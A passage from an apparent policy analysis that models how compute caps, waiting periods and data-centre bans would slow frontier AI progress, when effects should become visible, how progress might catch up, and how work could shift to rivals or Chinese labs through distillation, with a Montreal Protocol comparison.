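This rule concerns how fast compute grows, not how much of it there is. If a government cut research compute tenfold once and then let it grow at its old rate, the horizon would eventually return to its old growth rate. Every milestone would be delayed by as long as compute takes to grow tenfold, which is about two years if it triples annually. A lasting freeze on research compute would be much more severe, because progress would slow towards zero.

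Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms, so A is fixed. Horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales should then be a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both. A fit with the same slope for both families explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute. Because the Llama models all trained on the same text, whatever their size, Whitfill and colleagues also tried replacing each model's compute with the least that could have reached the same training error. This raised the figure to 95%.

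The fit is good, but it covers only two families, and most of the horizons are estimates from other benchmarks. The line also flattens a little at the top. More importantly, the test covers only the link between compute and the horizon, but the prediction for a slowdown depends just as much on whether experiment compute determines how fast algorithms improve.

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A model with a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the one-month horizon arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen in the slow period. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability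 arrives seven years late instead of two.

The forecast dates now look too late. They assume the old seven-month doubling time, but public models had already reached 27 hours by November 2026. At the recent pace, the best models would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in the second half of 2027, well before even the date forecast without a slowdown. An evaluator can still use the proportionality.

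It depends on the strong assumption that software can't drive progress by itself. In the model, only compute limits the search for better algorithms, so a million AI researchers would find them no faster than a hundred with the same chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts fail if AI labour can set off a self-sustaining acceleration without more compute. When they add human researchers to the model, whose numbers at OpenAI have grown about 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%. But AI labour can grow much faster than a human workforce. If compute quadruples each year and research labour, including AI, grows tenfold, the same formula gives a cut of only about 28%.

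A lack of chips may limit what labour can do. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses algorithms that help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his invented example, a new design is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one in a run of 10^20 calculations and four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. If most improvements were like this, a company with a fixed supply of compute would run short of improvements. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, given how companies probably measure algorithmic progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

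### When a company loses most of its research compute

A cap could remove most research compute at once, not just slow its growth. The AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model simulates how AI comes to automate its own development. In a version modified in 2026, a tenfold cut in research compute makes progress about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

That figure compares two cases in which compute and labour stop growing when AI reaches some milestone. In the second case, compute also falls tenfold at that moment. The slowdown factor is how many times longer the second case takes to reach a later milestone. Without any policy, compute would keep growing, so the slowdown relative to ordinary progress would be larger than sixfold.

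Three quantities describe the process. T is the amount of computation a company puts into training each year. A is again the efficiency of its algorithms. E is the effective compute built up in its best model, and it grows by T × A a year. The pace of progress, g, is the growth rate of E, so

g = T × A / E

The numerator grows at some rate h, and the denominator grows at rate g. The ratio therefore grows at rate h − g, which gives the equation

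g′ = g(h − g)

where g′ is the change in the pace per year. If h is above g, progress speeds up. If h is below g, it slows down. The pace settles when the two are equal.

On the day of the cut, T falls tenfold while A and E stay the same, so g also falls tenfold. The growth rate h falls by less, because with hardware fixed it equals the rate at which algorithms improve, and a company with a tenth of the compute can still do more than a tenth of the research. So h is now above g, and the pace begins to recover.

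Suppose g was 2.3 a year, which means effective compute was growing tenfold annually, and the cut lowers it to 0.23. Suppose also that h falls to 0.38, a sixth of 2.3, and stays there. The pace then rises from a tenth of its old level to about a ninth after one year, an eighth after two, and between a seventh and a sixth after five. Someone judging a one-year policy should therefore expect a slowdown of about ninefold, not sixfold. The recovery would be quicker if AI were rapidly speeding up research, because h would then be higher.

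How far the pace recovers depends on the hunt for new algorithms. Call the final slowdown factor N, and compare the two cases at the same level of capability. Since E is the same and T is ten times lower, the pace can be only N times lower if the restricted company's algorithms are 10/N times better. It has had to make up with ideas for what it lacks in chips. But better algorithms also make the next improvement harder to find, by a factor of (10/N)^β. If the cut reduces research effort by a factor of r,

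N = r × (10/N)^β

With r = 4 and β = 1, N² is 40, so the slowdown N is about 6.3. It is about 5.4 if β is 0.5 and 7.4 if β is 2. The slowdown is close to r when ideas hardly get harder to find, and it approaches tenfold when they get harder very quickly.

Most of the spread from 3.5 to 8 comes from uncertainty about how fast software is improving now. This is probably because, as in the previous model, if algorithms are improving quickly for a given growth in research effort, ideas can't be getting harder very fast, so β is low and the company recovers more of its pace. The next most important unknown is how much research effort depends on experiment compute, which determines r and is estimated from a poll of AI researchers. The stage at which the cut happens matters less. With the other quantities at their median values, N stays between 5.2 and about 6, and a cut two years before AI fully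 automates coding has a median effect of about fivefold.

### Compute as a stock or a flow

These results depend on how the model counts compute. Many models multiply all the training compute a company has ever used by the efficiency of its current algorithms. That is a reasonable shortcut when compute grows smoothly, but not after a sudden cut.

Suppose a company has used 100 units of compute at an efficiency of 1, so its effective compute is 100. A cap then limits the company to 10 more units a year, and its researchers immediately double the efficiency of its algorithms. If compute is a stock, the doubling applies to all the compute the company has ever used, including training that finished before the improvement, so effective compute after a year is (100 + 10) × 2, or 220. If compute is a flow, the doubling applies only to the new training, and the total is 100 + (10 × 2), or 120.

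A modeller who treats compute as a stock will therefore predict too small a slowdown. Software accounts for more than half of progress, so the predicted pace would fall by only about half or less. Dividing the whole stock by ten would cause a larger error in the opposite direction, because the company's best model would lose most of its capability overnight in the simulation. A real company would still have that model and could go on training it.

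The flow version also simplifies, by treating all of a company's training as one continuous run. Companies sometimes have to start again, for example with a new architecture. Starting again would take far longer on a tenth of the compute, so a real cut might slow progress somewhat more than the model predicts.

### Waiting periods, a late start and compute shares

The AI Futures Project has applied the same kind of modelling to milder policies. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median delays for two milestones. The earlier is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which would match the best people at AI research and so automate it fully. The later is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which would be able to automate nearly all white-collar work.

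| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept throughout the transition | SAR: about 2 weeks; TED-AI: about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | SAR: about 2 months; TED-AI: about 3.5 to 5 months |
| Six-week delay to a pretraining run, while research continues | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days |
| 15% cap on compute for capability research from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion: about a year |

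The last estimate comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). It covers the whole intelligence explosion (the period of rapid AI-driven progress), so it doesn't match Lifland's milestones exactly. Lifland stresses that his figures are medians of very wide distributions. His estimate for the 60- to 90-day wait also assumes, generously, that the wait would apply to every small improvement in a model.

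A waiting period delays TED-AI more than it delays SAR because the delays build up. A model that joins the research late also postpones the models it would have helped to build, and each of those has to wait in turn. The faster AI is speeding up research, the more a waiting period slows it. A company restricted to three-month-old models works at 71% of full speed if AI's help doubles the speed of research every six months, and at 25% if it doubles the speed every six weeks.

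The six-week pretraining delay has a tiny effect by comparison, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates it. Unlike in a complete halt, staff can keep running experiments and improving existing models, and the delayed run can start with better algorithms. Anthropic has announced voluntary versions of both this delay and the 14-day wait. On these figures, neither would be visible in a trend line.

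A 15% cap has a larger effect because it immediately removes a large part of an input. The size of the effect depends on how much of its compute the company was using for capability research before the cap. In Larsen and Dean's example of a compute disclosure, that share is 64%, so a 15% cap cuts it by a factor of 4.3. The estimate that a tenfold cut slows progress about sixfold can be scaled to other cuts using the rule that a cut by a factor of c slows progress by a factor of roughly c^0.78. A 4.3-fold cut would therefore slow progress about threefold, producing a year's delay after 18 months, which is broadly consistent with Larsen and Dean's estimate. If the company had been using only 30% of its compute for capability research, the same cap would slow it by a factor of only 1.7.

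Larsen and Dean want companies to start publishing verified figures for how they use compute, because without a figure from before a cap on research compute, nobody can say how large a slowdown the cap should have caused. A company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and have an independent auditor check the result. If the cap is a share of the company's compute, such as 15%, the company can still use more chips for research each year as its new data centres open, although these take time to build.

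The AI Futures Project's harsher scheme, which leaves 5% of compute for capabilities, would begin at Automated Coder, when AI fully automates software engineering. The group assumes that the 25% reserved for safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent on them directly. By the same rough scaling from 64%, the resulting effective share of 10% would mean about a fourfold slowdown, compared with about sevenfold for a true 5%. Much of the policy's effect therefore depends on how much capability research is labeled as safety research.

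The group's proposed nine-month waiting period would allow faster progress than the compute shares at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones. The shorter waits delay TED-AI by 1.7 to 2 times their length. At that rate, a nine-month wait would delay it by 15 months or more, but the multiple shrinks as the wait lengthens, so the actual delay may well be shorter. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly favour caps but would ideally combine the two, so that the cap slows progress immediately and the wait takes over later.

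### What would count against the models

The models differ on what limits progress. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, compute alone limits progress during steady growth. The model version behind the sixfold estimate also gives compute most of the weight, but it covers the period after a sudden cut and allows for AI labour. The estimates for waiting periods depend most on AI labour, because a waiting period has no effect if new models don't help with research. The AI Futures Project's figures all come from closely related simulations with many of the same inputs, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

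Whitfill and colleagues' rule may already have failed a test. It implies that the growth of research compute should have doubled when the pace of progress at Anthropic doubled, yet METR doesn't think faster growth in training compute was the cause. But Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports a sceptical reply, that the company's spending on compute has been growing even faster than its capabilities. The rule also depends on experiment compute, so METR's view doesn't quite refute it. Figures for total research compute before and after that October would settle the question. If compute growth halved in a future slowdown and the time horizon was still doubling at its old rate a year later, that would be strong evidence against the rule.

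Only a large, sudden cut in compute would test the flow model properly. Suppose a company's best model has a ten-hour horizon that would reach 100 hours in a year without the cut. If compute acts as a stock, a tenfold cut at most halves the pace, and the horizon still reaches at least 32 hours. If it acts as a flow, the horizon reaches only about 13 hours. Measuring several models should be enough to distinguish these outcomes, despite the errors in individual measurements.

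The same data would be almost no help in judging whether the sixfold figure is right. In this example, every value of N from 3.5 to 8 leaves the horizon between 12.7 and 13.3 hours after a year, because the pace has barely begun to recover from the immediate tenfold drop. An evaluator would need several years of data, or a period of much faster research, to tell a 3.5-fold slowdown from an eightfold one. If the pace stayed at a tenth of its old level for years, that would suggest that new ideas depend on compute far more than the modellers assume.

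For waiting periods, the most useful evidence comes from inside the company. On the day the wait ends, researchers switch from an older model to a newer one, and their output should rise. If it doesn't rise over several such switches, AI is contributing less than forecasters assumed, and the predicted delay is too long. The effect should also grow over time, so a large drop in the pace during the first few weeks of a 60-day rule would point to another cause, such as a shortage of chips.

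Compute limits may also set a company back less than their size suggests. With γ at 0.45, halving a company's training compute while keeping the same algorithms shortens its model's time horizon by only about 27%. This is one reason ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* predicts that American developers will keep more of their lead than many people think. The loss is larger if the limit also slows the search for better algorithms, so an evaluator should separately record how capable a model the company can train with today's methods and how quickly those methods are improving.

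## When the effect should appear

A prediction of how much a policy will slow AI also needs a date by which the effect should appear. A rise in interest rates can take a year or more to bring down inflation, and a limit on AI may be in force for months before anyone outside the companies can see a result. If nobody has agreed on the expected lag beforehand, critics can declare the policy useless too early, and supporters can credit it with a slowdown that began too soon for the policy to have caused it.

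### From the rule to a visible result

A cap on research compute first changes how a company divides its chips. With fewer chips for research, staff run fewer or smaller experiments and find fewer improvements for the next training run. The internal model from that run is therefore weaker or arrives later. The company eventually releases it, and customers gradually adopt it. The times below are rough estimates for a cap that exempts training already under way.

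| Step | What to observe | Who can see it | Time after the rule begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute allocation | Share of chips used for research, and chips reserved for future runs | The company, and auditors who read its records | Days to weeks |
| Experiments | Their number and size, and the gains in efficiency they bring | The company and auditors | 1 to 3 months |
| Training runs | Start date, size and length | The company and auditors | 3 to 6 months |
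| Internal models | Scores, and the date training finished | Evaluators with access | 6 to 9 months |
| Release | Scores of public models | Anyone | 9 to 12 months |
| Use | Revenue, users and business surveys | Customers, investors and statistical agencies | A year or more |

Suppose a cap begins on 1 January, a month into a four-month training run. The run ends on 1 April, post-training takes until 1 June, and the company releases the model on 1 August. If the next run starts on 1 April and follows the same schedule, its model comes out on 1 December. The public would wait eleven months for the first model trained entirely under the cap. Evaluators with inside access could test it two months earlier.

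Auditors could get a hint much sooner from hardware reservations. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that pretraining takes months of planning and dedicated hardware reservations. If a cap is working, developers will probably shrink or postpone their next reservation well before the run begins.

Other rules take effect at other steps. A pause on training stops runs the same day, and the first internal model to be missing should be the one that was closest to completion. A limit on releases is visible to everyone immediately but may leave the earlier steps unchanged. With a waiting period, researchers lose access to the newest model on the first day, but the delay builds up over several generations of models.

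### Limits on construction

A ban on new data centres takes the longest to have a visible effect, because it acts on chips the company does not yet have. Epoch AI estimates that companies can rent up to about $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, and that buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. Beyond that, they generally need a new data centre, which takes one to two years, or two to three for the largest sites and their power plants. If the world runs short of chips, manufacturers need about two years to upgrade a plant significantly and four to five to build an advanced one from scratch. Individual projects vary a great deal, since xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion site will take four to five years.

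Suppose a government bans new data centers but lets companies finish the ones they have started. If a data center takes 18 months to build, new ones will keep opening at the old rate for 18 months. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute grew about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a company's compute would more than triple before the ban had any effect on it. The company could then delay the effect on training further by moving chips from other uses. Epoch AI thought that leading companies could keep increasing their training compute fivefold a year for another year or two in this way, even if their total compute grew more slowly.

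Unchanged progress a year after such a ban is therefore no evidence that it has failed. The evaluator should look instead at building permits, construction starts, power contracts and chip orders, which ought to fall within weeks. Checking the months before the ban is also useful, since companies that expect one have a reason to break ground early.

Compute growth may slow even without a policy. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the lead time, because the company has to wait for larger projects. Investors will probably also want to see returns from one expansion before they pay for the next. Amodei has described the risk of ordering too much, saying that if Anthropic bought data centres on the assumption of $1 trillion in revenue and earned $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy (Fortune, 2026).

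Epoch AI projects that a company on OpenAI's path would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute in about 2035 instead of about 2030, which implies average growth of roughly 1.5-fold a year rather than 2.2-fold. If progress is proportional to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues argue, this slower growth alone would cut the pace of AI progress nearly in half. The projection starts from spending in mid-2025, and Epoch AI accepts that the effect could be smaller. But an evaluator whose forecast omits this effect could credit a construction ban with a slowdown that would have happened anyway.

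### Early signs inside the companies

Months pass between a change in a company's compute records and a change in its models' scores. Measures of how far AI has automated AI research can provide some evidence in the meantime. Chan and colleagues propose 14 such measures. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) lists others from a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and marks those that would be easiest or most valuable to collect.

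Both groups class tests of AI's research skills as possible leading indicators of automation, because models acquire a skill before companies rely on it. They warn that much of the information from inside companies lags, since it records automation that has already happened. But some of this information is an early sign of a slowdown. A company's compute records change after it decides to cut research, though still months before the next model's scores do.

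| Indicator | What a working slowdown should show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Division of compute | The share for experiments, training and internal AI agents falls | Staff may relabel research, or the company's total compute may grow |
| Compute efficiency | The compute needed to reach a fixed score falls more slowly | Larger training runs can look like better algorithms |
| Research skills of the best model staff may use | Under a waiting period, they stay behind the newest model's | Most tests cover coding, and models soon reach full marks |
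| Researchers' time | The shift from doing research to directing and checking AI slows | The company's priorities may have changed |
| Size of tasks given to AI | It grows more slowly | Managers may allow AI to do more without the AI having improved |
| Gap between internal and public models | It shrinks if the rule delays only internal use | It grows if the company delays releases, even with research at full speed |

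How a company divides its compute is the best early check on whether it is obeying a cap, and compute efficiency is the best check on whether the cap is slowing the search for ideas. If the compute needed to reach a given score was falling fourfold a year and now falls only twofold, algorithms are improving half as fast on a logarithmic scale. Chan and colleagues point out that this measure covers only how much compute a company needs to reach a known level. The best achievable score might be rising faster or not at all.

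Some of the proposed measures are too ambiguous to use alone. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking compute as a share of research spending, which should rise as AI replaces staff. A company that spends $8 billion on research compute and $2 billion on everything else has a share of 80%. If a cap halves its research compute, the share drops to 67%. If chip prices also rise by half, the share drops only to 75%, which makes the cap look much weaker than it is. The number of researchers is even harder to interpret. Automation may eventually reduce it, but until then AI can make researchers more valuable by making them more productive. A company short of compute might also hire more researchers to compensate.

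Steady indicators can also mislead. If AI can do every part of the research except choosing its direction, the people making that choice will limit the pace of the rest. Chan and colleagues note that automating this last task could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the measures. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves and might understate automation to avoid government intervention. Outside auditors could check some of the data, but some participants in the CSET workshop thought strict disclosure laws might make companies less candid in informal talks with officials.

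### Catch-up after a restriction ends

A policy can slow AI progress while it is in force and still cause little lasting delay if progress speeds up afterwards. How much it speeds up depends on the overhang, which is the gap between what companies have built and what they could build with the chips, data and ideas they have collected.

A pause on large training runs would leave much AI research unaffected. Calero cites an estimate, from one company in one year, that final training runs use only about 10% of research compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that even compute caps are unlikely by themselves to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This conclusion conflicts with models in which experiment compute is the main limit on new ideas. If the paper is right, companies would have much better algorithms at the end of a cap than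 at the start. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would probably need to restrict some research itself to restrain AI for more than a few months.

The effect of accumulating chips is easier to calculate. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an 18-month period of rapid AI progress in which a company's compute keeps growing whether or not it may use it for research. The growth is fast enough to double the company's research capacity every year. Each milestone requires a fixed amount of accumulated research, so a company that resumes with more chips gets through the remaining work faster. If a 12-month halt comes at the start, a milestone due in month t arrives in month t′, where

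2^(t′/12) = 2^(t/12) + 1

The first milestone is 12 months late. A milestone due in month 6 is 9.3 months late, one due in month 12 is 7.0 months late, and the last, due in month 18, is 5.2 months late. The delay shrinks by more than half even though no one breaks the rule.

A growing overhang also makes a restriction harder to maintain, because anyone who breaks it can make a larger jump. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which a rival starts six months behind the leader and both agree to pause. The rival would need 12 months of secret work to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years of growth in compute.

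AI use may also jump. *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear* (Leicht, 2024) argues that businesses and the public could adopt the first models after a lull much faster than earlier ones, because they would already have the systems and habits to use them. The early web is a precedent. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) attributes the web's rapid spread to the computers and modems people already had.

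There is little historical evidence that a technology itself fully catches up after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reviews several hundred graphs of technological progress and finds no good example of a full catch-up after a pause imposed from outside. The closest is the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war and did not properly resume until 1963, when drivers began using jet engines developed for aircraft. Records then rose very fast for two years without quite returning to the old trend.

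AI Impacts suggests that governments rarely lift bans completely, that investors and skilled staff leave a restricted field, and that suppliers improve their products more slowly when they lose a major customer. These reasons are plausible, but the search is weaker evidence than the number of graphs suggests, because few of the technologies had gone through a temporary ban while their inputs kept improving. One reader replied that AI may differ from most technologies because its main bottleneck could be compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

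The size of the overhang depends heavily on whether demand continues. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that a pause would reduce investment in chips, research and infrastructure together, and that developers would still have to work through many later steps one after another. A commenter disagreed, calculating that after a three-year pause companies could afford a training run with about 32,000 times the effective compute. That figure multiplies 64 times the compute per dollar, 64 times the algorithmic efficiency and eight times the spending. The calculation assumes that chipmakers and investors behave almost as if there had been no pause. Even if they did, extra resources would not bring a proportional gain in research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two research teams may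 duplicate each other's work.

The length of the restriction probably matters most. In six months, few people change careers and few chipmakers cancel a plant, so most of the inputs keep growing. Over five years, Calero expects weaker demand to slow the improvement of chips as well. But customers would still need chips to run existing models, so demand is unlikely to collapse completely.

To tell a lasting delay from a temporary one, an evaluator should measure the lag, in months, after the restriction ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities, that progress resumes at its old rate or that it returns to the curve it would have followed without a pause, and predicts an outcome between them. In the first case the lag stays the same, and in the second it shrinks towards zero.

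Suppose the best model's time horizon is 10 hours when a six-month halt ends, and horizons doubled every 3.6 months before it. Evaluators need a forecast made before the halt to measure how far progress has fallen behind it. If growth resumes at the old rate, the horizon reaches 57 hours nine months after the halt ends, and the lag is still six months. If companies catch up by doubling the horizon every 2.4 months, it reaches 135 hours and the lag shrinks to a month and a half. Evaluators could probably tell these outcomes apart at nine months, but not at three, when the horizons would be 18 and 24 hours, a difference well within ordinary measurement error.

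The size of the first training run after the halt would give an earlier clue. If that run is as large as the one the company would have been doing by then without the halt, the company has already caught up in training compute. Before the halt ends, evaluators should also record the company's unused chips and stored training data.

### The Montreal Protocol

The lag was much longer for ozone-depleting chemicals, but scientists could calculate it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. It first required them to halve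 their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required rich countries to phase out CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

CFC production fell steeply from the end of the 1980s, but the concentration of CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, kept rising until about 1994. CFC-12, which lasts longer in the air, did not peak until the early 2000s. The delay was partly because old refrigerators and foam kept leaking gas made years earlier, and partly because natural processes remove only about 2% of the CFC-11 in the atmosphere each year. Near the peak, that was about 120,000 tonnes a year, while emissions in the late 1980s were roughly 350,000 tonnes a year. Emissions therefore had to fall by about two-thirds before the concentration could stop rising.

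The ozone layer is recovering even more slowly. In its 2022 assessment, the World Meteorological Organization projected that the layer would return to its 1980 level in about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. Someone who judged the treaty in 1992 by CFC concentrations would have called it a failure, even though production figures already showed that it was working.

Scientists also detected a violation by comparing measurements with the forecast. Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006, so its concentration should have kept falling steadily. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, or about 25%, though changes in atmospheric circulation might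 account for up to half of the apparent increase. New production of CFC-11 was the most likely explanation, and a growing difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres suggested that the source was in the north.

Data from Montzka's remote stations were not enough to locate the source of the extra CFC-11. In a 2019 *Nature* paper, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of it to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They used computer models of the wind and measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, which were close enough to detect individual plumes of polluted air. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. Too few stations covered other regions to locate the rest. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese factories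 using CFC-11 to make insulating foam.

China stepped up its inspections, and global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that emissions had returned to about their 2008–2012 level. Some of the illegally produced gas remains in foam and will leak out for decades.

Evaluators of an AI slowdown could use compute records as ozone scientists used production reports, and model scores as those scientists used air samples. If the records show full compliance but scores are still rising at the old rate after the expected lag, either the forecast is wrong or some research is going unreported. However, a company can hide a model from evaluators in a way that it can't hide gas released into the atmosphere. Scientists also took more than five years to report the new emissions, which would be far too slow for AI.

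### A timetable for checking

The timetable compares a cap on research compute with a ban on new data centres. If either policy ends early, the evaluator should measure the lag again nine to twelve months after it ends.

| Time after the rule begins | Cap on research compute | Ban on new data centres |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Compute records and reservations for future training runs should have changed. Check for relabelled work. | Permits, construction starts and chip orders should have fallen. Check for a rush before the ban. |
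| Six months | Experiments and new training runs should be smaller, and efficiency gains slower. Treat model scores only as a warning, because even a halved pace would usually escape detection. | Total compute should still be growing at about the old rate. Check whether companies are moving chips from customers to training. |
| One year | Compare internal models with the forecast made before the rule. The first public models trained under it should be appearing. | Fewer sites should be due to open in the coming months. Expect little or no effect on capability. |
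| Two years | Measure the delay again, allowing for the partial recovery that models predict after a compute cut. | Compare total compute with a forecast that allows for longer lead times. Look for the first effects on internal models. |

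## Checking whether the work moved elsewhere

A company can pass every check in that timetable while AI advances almost as fast as before, because the restricted work has moved to a rival, another country or a part of the company the rule does not cover. An evaluator therefore has to look for unexpected growth outside the restricted activity.

| Route | What an evaluator would notice | What else could explain it |
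|---|---|---|
| Rival companies | A rival's internal models beat the forecast made before the rule, and it hires the restricted company's researchers or takes over its chip orders | The rival was about to speed up anyway |
| Other countries | Foreign companies use more chips and gain on the leaders on a fixed capability scale | One unusually strong release |
| Unreleased models | Internal scores pull further ahead of public ones | Longer safety testing before release |
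| Methods the rule does not count | Capability keeps rising while the restricted quantity falls | Better algorithms that would have come anyway |
| Undeclared compute | Chipmakers have delivered more chips than companies declare, or a site uses more power than its declared chips need | Resale, breakdowns and chips in storage |

Suppose the leading company stops work for six months while its nearest rival, two months behind, continues at its usual pace. After two months the rival reaches the leader's level and passes it. From then on, the world's best model is two months behind where it would have been without the halt. An evaluator who tested only the leader's models would report a six-month delay.

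If a slowdown delays the restricted companies by D months and the nearest unrestricted company trails them by G months, the frontier is generally delayed by only the smaller of D and G. The delay is even shorter if the unrestricted company speeds up by hiring staff and renting chips that the restricted companies no longer need. The evaluator should therefore judge the best model anywhere, including internal models, and score each company separately to see which one leads.

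### When a limit on training compute misses the work

A limit on training compute is easy to get around if it counts only pretraining. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their combined compute. Pretraining's share falls from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, while post-training's rises from about 5% to 55%.

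A rule that made the two companies halve their pretraining would therefore free only 3.5% of their compute, which they could use for more post-training. Published figures would show training runs shrinking, so the policy would look like a pause. If capability kept growing at 95% of its usual pace, a year under the rule would delay the frontier by 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 months, or about 18 days, which is far too little for any current test to detect.

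The 95% is an illustration, and the true figure could be much lower. Pretraining produces the model that post-training improves, so a strict limit on pretraining would probably slow progress more over time. Regulators could instead cap all research compute. Companies might then give their models more computing time to answer each question, or combine several smaller models that each fall under the limit.

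### What a US slowdown would do to Chinese AI

Many opponents of a US slowdown expect China to continue and take the lead. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. If Chinese companies kept up their pace during a US halt, even a long one would delay the frontier by only about seven months.

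ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis questions whether Chinese companies could keep up their pace. It uses IFP's estimate that the top US companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should put China about 13 months behind. IFP attributes about 6.5 months of China's catching up to distillation, which Toner (2026) described to the Senate as prompting one AI model to produce training data for another.

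If 16 times as much compute yields a gain of 13 months, each of the four doublings yields 3.25 months. The 6.5 months gained from distillation therefore equal two doublings, so on these figures distillation helps Chinese companies as much as four times as many chips would. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* makes the same comparison.

ChinaTalk suspects that the total benefit of following the US is somewhat larger, and calls it "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. A company a few months behind can buy specialised training data after the price has fallen, copy proven efficiency gains, and learn from blog posts, gossip or stolen secrets. Knowing that something is possible also helps. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures,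 within seven months of its release.

Drafting affects how much a slowdown delays the frontier. Suppose US companies halt for a year and Chinese companies do not. If Chinese progress continues at its usual pace, Chinese models pass the American ones after seven months, so the halt delays the frontier by seven months. Now suppose Chinese companies can copy their way up to the American level, but can't go beyond it until their own chips and research would have taken them that far unaided, which takes 13 months. The halt ends first, so the frontier is delayed by the full year. The actual delay would probably fall between seven months and a year, because companies can use copied capabilities in their own research.

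A mild cap on US research compute might slow both countries, but a severe one could eventually give China the lead. If US companies halved their research compute, their advantage would fall from 16-fold to eightfold, and they would eventually lose about three months of their 13-month lead. A tenfold cut would leave them with a 1.6-fold advantage, or a lead of about two months, which China could easily close through distillation. These estimates assume that China devotes a similar share of its compute to research.

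If US companies delayed the release of each model by six more months, Chinese companies would have to learn from models six months older. The gap between public models might hardly change, even as the best American internal model moved further ahead of the best Chinese one. ChinaTalk adds about two months to Epoch AI's seven-month gap because US companies already hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

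### Objections to the drafting argument

The benefit of distillation is hard to measure. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports an experiment in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Distillation clearly works, but a small model's improvement from copying a much stronger one is weak evidence of how many months a company near the frontier gains.

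*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a start, and that the large improvements come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Chinese companies could also pay domestic experts to write training data, though this is slower and costs more. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examines the three distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 and finds that their likely effect was very mixed and that DeepSeek's use of distillation was quite small.

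Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a cutoff would be only a temporary setback. It argues that independent companies such as Moonshot rely on distillation because they lack data, whereas Alibaba and ByteDance can use data from their other businesses. It also noted that Anthropic had not caught the big technology companies distilling, but in September Anthropic attributed a campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. ByteDance fits the argument better. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned distillation of rivals' models, partly because copying could narrow the gap but was unlikely to put ByteDance ahead.

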